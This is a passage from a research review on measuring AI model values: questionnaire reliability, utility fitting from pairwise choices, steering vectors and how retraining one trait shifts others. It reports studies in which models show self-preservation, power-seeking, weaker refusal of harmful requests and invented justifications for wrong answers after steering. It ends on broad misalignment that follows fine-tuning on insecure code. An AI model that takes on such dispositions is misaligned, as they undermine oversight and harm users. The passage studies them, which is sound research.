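Unstable answers can still produce a dependable average, as a test with many unreliable questions can still rank students fairly well. Generalisability theory, a statistical method from psychology, divides the variance in scores among its sources and calculates how much of each remains after averaging. For models that each answer the same *n*ᵢ items under the same *n*ₚ prompts, the reliability of their average scores is:

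$$R = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_p}}$$

Here σ*ₘ*² is the variance between models' general positions, which the researcher wants to measure. The terms σ*ₘᵢ*² and σ*ₘₚ*² are the variance from how models differ in their reactions to particular items and to particular prompts, respectively. The residual σ*ₑ*² contains sampling noise and models' reactions to specific combinations of item and prompt.

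As a hypothetical example, suppose these variances are 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40. With one item under one prompt, the reliability is 0.10/1.00 = 0.10. With 20 items under ten prompts, it is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.015 + 0.02 + 0.002), or about 0.73. The individual answers are still just as unstable, but averaging them cancels most of the variation specific to particular items and prompts.

It matters how the researcher spends the extra questions. The last three designs below all collect 200 answers from each model.

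| Items | Prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.73 |

Testing a model with 200 items under one prompt is hardly better than using 20, because the prompt affects every answer in the same way. Repeating one item in the same words would be even worse, since repetition only removes sampling noise.

The example also shows how a single answer can be both stable and mostly item-specific. If a researcher asks only about bribes but uses ten prompts, the average answer measures the model's attitude to bribes with a reliability of 0.40/0.46, or 0.87, because the model's general position and its reaction to that item both count as signal. As a measure of honesty in general, the same average has a reliability of only 0.10/0.46, or 0.22. The disagreement over whether models have stable value dimensions or only item-specific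 responses is therefore partly about which of these two quantities a score is supposed to measure.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial in which simulated language models grade short pieces of writing. Repeated runs with the same model and prompt agreed closely, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard measure of agreement. But when the calculation also included variation from the choice of prompt and model, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Running the same prompt five times raised it only to 0.78, while running four prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

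Hung presented 15 outcomes to eight models in five formats, five times each, and ran the full analysis on the five models with complete data. Hung wanted to know which outcomes each model preferred to others, so the analysis counted a model's particular reaction to an outcome as signal, not error. Only 12.4% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was stable across formats, and the other 87.6% depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the analysis still attributed an average of 27.8% to format, so some of the measured share is an artefact, but probably not most of it.

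Reliability was 0.05 with one format and one run, and 0.35 with all five formats and five runs. Doubling the runs would raise it from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.52. Hung estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Preferences about human oversight were an exception, with a reliability of 0.89 in the existing design.

In a study by Sakhawat and colleagues, cited by Barmettler, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance in political scores and the phrasing less than 2%. This result need not conflict with Hung's, though it gives almost the opposite impression. Hung compared very different formats, such as forced choices and exchange rates, and standardised the scores in a way that removed overall differences between models. A study that keeps those differences and changes only a few words should find that the model explains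 a much larger share of the variance. Each percentage applies only to the models and prompts in its own study.

### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging across prompts reduces effects that differ between them, but not a bias they all share. In the invented example, suppose half of the variance between models' general positions comes from a preference for high numbers, and all ten prompts use 5 for the honest answer. The reliability is still 0.73, because the preference is stable, but honesty now accounts for only 0.05/0.137, or 36%, of the variance in the scores. Reversing the scale in half of the prompts would reduce this bias, but not a tendency to give respectable answers. Adding more paraphrases wouldn't remove that tendency either, and would only make the measurement of it more precise.

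Kishore built a similar flaw into the simulated ratings by making the models reward longer texts. Ratings averaged over four prompts and three models had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with human ratings, so the usual checks did not detect the flaw. The preference for length had even increased the apparent signal. It appeared only in a separate test that compared the difference between model and human ratings with text length.

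The formula above also covers only differences between models. If a prompt raises every model's score by the same amount, their ranking is as reliable as before, but a statement such as "this model is more honest than the average person" may become false. A researcher who makes claims about a model's level, rather than its rank, must also count these shared shifts as error, which lowers the reliability. In Kishore's simulation, a single rating had a reliability of 0.74 for ranking texts and 0.67 for judging their level.

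A reliable average may also not match the model's answers in any situation where people use it. GPT-3.5's economic scores in English and French average −3.3, but it scored −5.7 in one language and −0.9 in the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that models' answers fluctuate around a stable centre, but this has the same limitation, because a user gets the model's answer in one situation, not the centre of its answers across 625 situations.

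Averaging answers to one type of question can also miss how models answer another. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass partly by arguing that models lean the same way on many political tests. Barmettler points out that those tests all use abstract statements or policy proposals. On a Swiss election questionnaire, models agreed most with left-wing parties, but on real referenda most of them agreed more with centrist ones. Among the eight models in both analyses, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the referenda allowed only yes or no votes. Two models voted no on 83% and 94% of the referenda, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative, and a left–right score cannot describe that pattern.

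The invented variances illustrate how poorly an average over several prompts can predict results under a particular one. Suppose a company plans to use one of the models with a new system prompt and wants to know how honest its answers will be under that prompt, averaged over many items. Models' positions under a single prompt have a variance of 0.30, of which 0.10 carries over from other prompts and 0.20 is specific to that prompt. The average over 20 items and ten other prompts has a reliability of 0.73, but it would explain only about 24% of the differences between models under the new prompt. Twenty items under the company's own prompt would measure those differences with a reliability of 0.90, using a tenth as many answers.

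## Whether choices between outcomes fit one scale of value

If a model's choices between pairs of outcomes are consistent enough, a researcher can place all the outcomes on a single scale from worst to best. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and concluded that large ones have coherent value systems. Later studies found less consistency. Even perfectly consistent choices would not show whether a few values explain them.

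### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each model pairs of outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and usually repeated it ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select pairs, favouring those whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

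They then fitted a Thurstonian model, related to the one that Okada and colleagues used for matched statements. It treats an outcome's utility, meaning how much the language model values it, as a number that varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

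Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose outcome X has a mean utility of 2 and Y has a mean of 1. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model chooses X 92% of the time. If X's standard deviation is 2 instead, the figure falls to 69%.

When two outcomes were close in value, some models chose the same letter regardless of which outcome was listed first. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed letter as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders counts these answers as a 50% preference for each outcome, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better after this averaging.

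### Evidence for a single scale

The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. No single scale can produce a cycle. A model choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The rate fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated highly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels.

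These results show that large models' forced choices are far from random. But the outcomes range from a free kayak to an asteroid impact, so many triples are easy to order, and a model could avoid most cycles by knowing what people usually prefer. The robustness tests also kept the two-option format, whereas Hung changed the format and found that most of the variation in preferences depended on it. One of the best-known findings is also sensitive to format. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In response, Khan and colleagues ran their test with a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose every time.

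*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. Accuracy was highest for religions (98.6%) and lowest for political policies (92.1%). The outcomes about religions, animals and countries each gave a number of lives saved in a named group. A model that mostly chose the larger number would be easy to predict on these, so the policies are the harder test. The paper also found that offering models their preferred outcomes did not improve their work.

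### Varying an outcome by degrees

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT), tested whether models' choices between two options stay consistent when one option is made better or worse. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is a better version of A, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its choices form a cycle: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+.

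The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, which made a seven-step ladder with the original. One ladder runs from a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever. After several checks, 100 ladders remained. The models compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, with the order reversed in half of the trials. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, which should never fall as the steps improve.

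When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. When they compared the steps with the fixed statements, only 59.5% of the curves never fell as the steps got better. In one example from *Incoherent Values?*, MINT's online presentation of the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death. It chose the person's happiness less often when the person was "happy" than when the happiness was "mild, low-key".

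The study covered 16 model configurations. The table shows the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant rising trend.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
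| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

The other four were Llama 3.1 8B (60.0% of curves never fell), Mistral Small (59.8%), Ministral 3B (58.2%) and the base version of GLM-4.5 (10.1%). Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with model size and that reasoning usually improves it.

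The 40.5% of curves that fell at least once is an upper limit on the share with a full cycle. A drop from 20 wins to 19 counts as a fall, but a full cycle requires the model to choose the worse step over the fixed statement more than half the time and the better step over it less than half the time. The main results do not include a count of full cycles.

A model can also score well on this measure by ignoring the ladder. If it always saves the alligator, however happy the person would be, its curve is flat and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat and it had the fewest rising trends. Reasoning reduced the share of rising trends in all six models in the table, so part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from flatter curves. The base model's low score is hard to compare with the rest because the researchers calculated it from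 the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, and even a tiny dip in those probabilities counts as a fall.

Another test produced results more favourable to the models. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons, then used it to predict the model's choices in the rest from the step number and the fixed statement. They paired trials where the model chose the ladder option with trials where it did not. The formula gave the first kind of trial a higher probability of that choice in 91.8% of pairs, compared with 66.4% when the step numbers were shuffled. Models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, but a small improvement does not always make them more likely to choose it.

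### One ordering or several

Inconsistent choices can also arise when a model switches between orderings that are each consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They also chose which of 50 kinds of people a runaway car should kill in the Moral Machine, a set of traffic dilemmas.

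If a language model usually prefers *i* to *j* and *j* to *k*, many single-scale models of choice imply that it prefers *i* to *k* at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. In nearly all cases, the observed choices violated this condition more than chance would explain, even with wording and order held fixed.

That rules out a single scale on which every item has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise differ between outcomes. In the earlier example, X has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and Y has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Add an outcome Z with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under their model, X is chosen over Y 69% of the time, Y over Z 92% and X over Z 83%. The condition requires the last figure to be at least 92%, so these choices violate it even though all three outcomes lie on one scale.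 Full cycles are stronger evidence against a single scale. Chawla and colleagues report one from GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, which often predicted held-out pairs better than a single ordering did, especially for the traffic dilemmas and half-lives. On the traffic dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, which protected children and pregnant women. It was 1.9 for the older Gemma 3 12B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The last figure is the least certain because, in simulations, the method became less accurate with five orderings.

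Chawla and colleagues interpret several orderings on moral questions as several systems of value, but they call the same pattern confusion on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. Since the statistics are the same in both cases, a mixture of moral orderings could also reflect confusion about particular items.

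Asking models to judge options in different ways adds further inconsistency. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had six models judge flights, apartments and hotels for a user whose preferences the prompt described. It tested only whether one number per option could account for a model's judgments, regardless of where the numbers came from. The judgments still disagreed persistently, particularly between different types of question.

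### Rankings of values from dilemmas

Some researchers rank values directly, which requires far fewer numbers than assigning a utility to every outcome. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a method by Chiu and colleagues that uses 3,000 dilemmas about AI risk and 16 values. When a model chooses an action, each value that supports it gets a win, and each value that supports the rejected action gets a loss. These results are used to calculate an Elo rating for each value, as in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Researchers also ask the model directly which of two values is more important, so they can compare the ranking based on its answers with the one based on its choices.

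*brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats each question as a contest between two values and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian one but uses a logistic curve. An added term accounts for questions whose phrasing favours one side. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses everyday dilemmas from Reddit to calculate how often a language model prefers each of four values to the others, both overall and within each community.

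The breakdown by community matters because an overall ranking can hide opposite patterns. Suppose a model is given equal numbers of dilemmas about work and family, and puts honesty above kindness in 80% of the work dilemmas and 20% of the family ones. The two values tie overall, even though the model favors honesty in work dilemmas and kindness in family ones.

Ratings of this kind can be calculated from any set of choices, just as questionnaire averages can be calculated from any set of answers. In the method that credits several values at once, two values that usually support the same action will also get similar ratings, even if the model responds to only one of them. To show that the ratings describe values the model applies, a researcher would have to use them to predict its choices in new dilemmas and compare those predictions with ones based on the situation alone.

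### Five hundred utilities or a few values

A utility for each of 500 outcomes is 500 item-specific numbers. They can predict a choice between two outcomes already on the scale, but they provide no way to place a new outcome on it. If a few values produce the utilities, the outcome's attributes should predict them:

$$\mu_i(o) = c_i + \sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k(o) + e_i(o)$$

Here *c* is a constant, *a* is the amount of attribute *k* in outcome *o*, *w* is the weight model *i* gives to that attribute, and *e* is the part of the utility specific to the outcome. If there are only a few attributes and *e* is small, a few weights can replace the 500 numbers.

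In an invented example, an assistant either lies or tells the truth, and its answer helps nobody, one person or two people. Two models have the following utilities for the six outcomes.

| Assistant's answer | People helped | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Lie | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lie | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Truth | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Truth | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Truth | 2 | 6 | 1 |

Suppose both models always choose the outcome with the higher utility. Neither model's choices form a cycle, and a single scale predicts all 15 of each model's choices. But Model P follows a simple rule, adding one point for each person helped and four if the assistant tells the truth. Model Q's average utility is 3 whether the assistant lies or tells the truth, and also 3 for each number of people helped, so weights on honesty and helping explain none of the differences among its utilities.

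The researcher leaves out the last outcome, fits the weights to the other five and predicts the missing utility. For Model P, the prediction is 6, which is exactly right. For Model Q, the prediction is 5.8, near the top of the scale, but the actual utility is 1. An auditor could safely extend Model P's scores to a new outcome of the same kind, but not Model Q's.

Having only a few values also doesn't guarantee that a model ranks outcomes in one consistent order. If Model P gave most of the weight to honesty in some runs and to helping in others, its combined choices could contain cycles even though only two attributes mattered. Honesty is also a value dimension on which models differ only if its weight varies between models. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities became more similar as models became more capable, which leaves less variation for such a dimension to explain.

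### Partial tests of the difference

Mazeika and colleagues found that when outcomes differed only in the quantity of one good, such as lives saved in one country, a logarithmic curve with two parameters often fitted the utilities closely. But they fitted the parameters separately for each good and excluded goods that the curve fitted badly. They also scored outcomes by how much each would help AIs similar to the model spread, and for some models this score correlated with utility at more than 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance.

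Their principal component analysis of 150 policy proposals found a clear left–right component. The analysis included more than 30 politicians and party averages, all simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. The models themselves clustered together, so the component mostly describes how the simulated politicians differ.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) came closer to the test. Language models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and effectiveness. The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from 400 problems and used the weights to predict choices on 100 new ones. Across four model families, with and without reasoning, 80.4% of the predictions were right. However, the options contained only the four attributes, so the models had little else to respond to. The researchers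 also estimated the weights separately for drugs, policies and software. Safety was an attribute of both drugs and policies, so they could have checked whether its weight in one predicted choices in the other.

*Task Preferences*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with more varied options. Models chose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks, and the best predictors of their preferences were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were judged to be. Claude Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. A value dimension requires this kind of difference in weights, but separate correlations do not show how well the attributes together would predict preferences for new tasks.

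*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) predicted utilities for 1,000 tasks that were not used to fit the predictor. But it predicted them from a model's internal activations, which contain far more information than a few named attributes.

None of these studies tested whether a few attributes could predict utilities across outcomes as varied as Mazeika and colleagues' 500. A researcher could have people rate those outcomes on perhaps ten attributes, such as harm, fairness and personal gain. The researcher could then use 400 of the outcomes to estimate how much weight each model gives each attribute, and predict the model's utilities for the other 100. Excluding whole topics from the 400, such as all the outcomes about money, would make the test harder, because near-copies of an outcome could otherwise appear in both groups. As with questionnaire items, the predictions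 should also be more accurate than those based on other models' average utilities.

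## Value directions inside the model and the effects of retraining

Questionnaires and choice tasks record only what a model writes. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also read the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can alter those numbers or train the model further, and check which answers change together.

### Extracting a direction and adding it back

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers, so an activation is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space. If activations during honest replies tend to lie in a different region from activations during dishonest ones, the line from one region to the other is a candidate honesty direction.

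A common way to find the direction is to subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{honest}} - \bar a_{\text{dishonest}}$$

The model's activations might differ in this way without affecting its answers. Researchers therefore add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is generating text, a technique called steering:

$$a^{*} = a + \alpha v$$

If each activation had only two numbers, honest replies might average (3, 1) and dishonest ones (1, 2), which gives *v* = (2, −1). Adding half of *v* to an activation of (1, 2) moves it to (2, 1.5), halfway to the honest average. If the model's replies then become more honest, the direction affects them. Very strong steering damages the model's general abilities, so researchers limit α and compare the result with that of a random direction.

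A successful test doesn't identify a unique direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment and added random vectors at right angles to them. On average, this changed the effect of steering by only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations. If the random vector is as long as the original, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original, so rather different directions can have nearly the same effect.

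### A single axis of judgment

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the broadest claim about value directions in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model responded either by choosing "A" for support or "B" for opposition, or by rating its support from 0 to 9.

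The researchers defined the axis using 134 statements, chosen so that the model supported about half of them. They recorded the activation at the last token before each answer and ran a principal component analysis with the statements as rows. At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance. A statement's position on this component correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice, and no other component correlated above 0.3. The rating format gave a similar component.

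Steering along this axis also changed how the model judged the sentiment of news headlines. The labels in that task were "M" and "N", so a preference for the letter "A" cannot explain the effect. Steering also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". The researchers found similar axes in all eight models they tested.

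These results are good evidence of a common mechanism for judgment, but probably not of a value dimension. The rows in the analysis were statements given to one model, so the axis describes how that model's activations differ between statements it supports and statements it opposes. A model with 175 unrelated opinions could have the same axis, because something in its activations must determine whether it writes "A" or "B".

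The axis is also not very specific to values. When the model judged claims about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b", the claims' positions on the judgment axis correlated at 0.995 with their positions on an axis derived from the same claims. A correlation this high is fairly easy to reach, because true and false claims form two groups and any two axes that clearly separate the groups will agree. But the result does show that the judgment axis separates true claims from false ones about as well as it separates supported opinions from opposed ones. Lu and colleagues therefore describe it as combining what is good with what is true.

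Steering raised or lowered the model's average support across all the statements, as a general tendency to approve would. A value such as concern for personal liberty should instead raise support for some statements and lower it for others. The honesty questionnaire can distinguish the two because steering towards approval should raise agreement with both refusing bribes and buying stolen goods, while steering towards honesty should raise agreement with the first and lower it with the second.

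If the axis does control approval, it could help explain the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. Such control would also make a model's stated reasons less useful as evidence of its values. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a wrong answer, it often made up an argument for that answer, for example that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h".

### Ten directions for Schwartz's values

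In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. They had three small models from the Qwen and Llama families answer about 26,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, both without a system prompt and with one telling the model to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. The difference in average activations between replies that did and did not express it gave an "intrinsic" direction without the system prompt and a "prompted" direction with it.

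Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the intrinsic directions raised scores for the target value by an average of 1.86 points on the English version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which has a six-point scale. The prompted directions raised them by 2.44. The researchers had used this questionnaire to choose the layer to steer, so these figures are somewhat favourable, but the directions also worked in four other languages and in written answers to dilemmas. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of conduct in text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both.

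The intrinsic directions may partly reflect the topic of conversation. A question about climate change is more likely than one about spreadsheets to draw a reply that expresses concern for nature, and averaging over thousands of questions doesn't remove this difference. When the researchers subtracted each value's intrinsic direction from its prompted one, they found a similar remainder for all ten values, which they link to following instructions in general. Studies that assign values in the prompt, as Rozen and colleagues did, may therefore measure compliance along with the value.

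For each value, Han and colleagues also calculated a direction common to the intrinsic and prompted versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components explained 72.5% of the variance among these ten shared directions, far more than the roughly 22% expected if the directions were unrelated. Ten unrelated directions vary along nine dimensions once their average is subtracted, so two components would explain about two-ninths of the variance.

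Directions can lie mostly in a plane without forming a circle in the order Schwartz predicted. The researchers tested the order by rotating and scaling the arrangement to match the theoretical circle as closely as possible, then scoring the fit, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Four broad groups of values | Four groups, random directions | Ten values | Ten values, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
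| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Han and colleagues describe the fit for the four groups as strong, but even random directions scored above 0.5 because there were only four points to place. For the ten values, only Qwen2.5-7B clearly did better than random directions. All three models did better than arrangements with shuffled labels, which scored about 0.17. The agreement with Schwartz's theory is therefore partial, and most of the evidence for it comes from one model.

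Random directions are also not the most relevant baseline, because word meanings alone could produce a circle. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested this with the 57 items of Schwartz's questionnaire, without having a model answer them. They used embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers as Sentence-BERT does. They then subtracted the average list from each item's list to remove what all the items had in common, and calculated how the 19 values were related.

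The correlations between values in the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those in people's answers, which explains 55% of the variance. A map of the embeddings was roughly circular, and its two dimensions had congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 with the human map. Cronbach's alpha was slightly higher for the embeddings (0.77 on average) than for people (0.70). These results come from the best of five embedding models, and the questionnaire is online, so the model may have seen it in training. Still, the results show that much of Schwartz's structure is available from the text of the items.

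These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because Pellert and colleagues compared their map with human data, not the theoretical circle. A fairer test would be to embed the definitions of the ten values, fit them to the same circle, and check whether the directions inside the model fit better. If they didn't, the circle would show that the model represents what the values mean, which is different from having those values. The steering results would still hold, because similarity of wording alone cannot increase a model's power-seeking in a game.

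Researchers also disagree about how many directions there are. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the directions for the Big Five traits were nearly independent and that the directions of greatest variance were useless for steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), some trait directions were correlated, and forcing them to be independent made steering much less effective. A direction depends on the examples and method used to extract it, so counting directions is no more objective than counting factors in a questionnaire.

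### How training one trait changes others

Retraining changes a model's weights, whereas steering only changes its activations temporarily. Hunter and colleagues studied how far the effects of retraining spread by measuring 24 traits, including honesty-humility, power-seeking, care for the user and several ethical outlooks. Each trait had at least 100 test questions of its own, and GPT-5.6-luna scored the answers from 0 to 100.

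The researchers tried to strengthen each trait in four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but used all four methods only on Qwen3.5-9B.

In 237 runs that successfully moved their target trait, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the target (a median ratio of 0.27). This ratio alone is little evidence for or against value dimensions, because it would be about the same whether every other trait changed a quarter as much as the target, or a quarter of them changed as much as the target and the rest did not change. Only the second pattern would suggest a distinct group of related traits.

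Factor analysis of 19 of the traits did find groups. Three factors explained about half the variance:

| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, appetite for risk 0.83, power-seeking 0.81 |
| Care | agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68 |
| Honesty and rules | honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

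The labels in the first column are shorthand for the traits beside them. The factors were very similar in all three starting models, but they leave out some important effects. For example, self-preservation had a loading of almost zero on all three factors, yet fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

Retraining can show which trait affects which, but factor analysis cannot, because correlations have no direction. Fine-tuning for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. If the two were opposite ends of one dimension, both effects should be substantial. Across all pairs of traits, the effect of one trait on the other predicted the reverse effect only weakly for fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.18) and moderately for reinforcement learning (0.56).

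The pattern of side effects also depended on the training method. Patterns from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correlated at 0.42, whereas patterns from fine-tuning different starting models correlated at 0.71. If side effects came only from dimensions built into a model, the method should matter less. However, fine-tuning used the same 50 examples per trait for every model, which would make the results similar across models whatever their internal structure. Reinforcement learning did not use the example answers, and its patterns still correlated at 0.63 across models, so the examples are unlikely to explain all the agreement.

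Much of the change was unrelated to the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues use "drift" to mean the average effect of training on all the other traits, and it predicted the side effects of a fine-tuning run with a correlation of 0.58. Whichever trait was being trained, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more, refuse harmful requests less and show less care for the user. These changes mostly moved the model towards its base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits, or 0.72 after allowing for scores that moved towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning may partly undo the model's earlier training as an assistant.

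The researchers subtracted each method's average change before the factor analysis, so a constant drift cannot have produced the factors. But runs that moved their target further had larger side effects. If drift also grows with the strength of training, some of it would remain after the subtraction and make unrelated traits correlate.

### The judge and the training examples

The factors could also come from how the judge scores answers. If GPT-5.6-luna gives harsh language low scores for agreeableness and care and high scores for punitiveness, any training that makes a model harsher will seem to change three traits. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 1,200 of the same answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's. This agreement makes errors specific to one judge less likely, but both judges used the same instructions and could both score harshness as a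 lack of care.

Two features of the design limit the problem. The judge scored each trait on answers to a separate set of questions, so a single harsh answer couldn't lower several scores. The researchers also removed or rewrote questions whose reference answers differed strongly on more than one unintended trait. Neither precaution would stop a change of tone across all of a model's answers from affecting several scores.

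Overlap in the training examples is harder to rule out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the reference answers. If its narcissistic answers also took bold risks and boasted of great intelligence, a model trained on them would learn all three, and the first factor would reflect how Claude Sonnet 4.6 portrays a narcissist. Hunter and colleagues found a related effect in an earlier experiment when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from other models. Llama's traits shifted towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. Repeating the main study with examples by several different writers would show whether the same factors appear.

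Activations provided little support for the behavioural groups. In another early experiment, the researchers measured how fine-tuning for each of 24 traits shifted the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base on neutral prompts. In all 276 pairs of traits, the two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, mainly because of a component common to all the training runs. After the researchers removed this component, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Only one of the six behavioural factors in that early version, empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. This is weak evidence against the factors because neutral prompts may not bring out a trait, but nobody has yet found a direction corresponding to each factor.

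### Emergent misalignment and the choice of a persona

The best-known case of dispositions changing together is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching.

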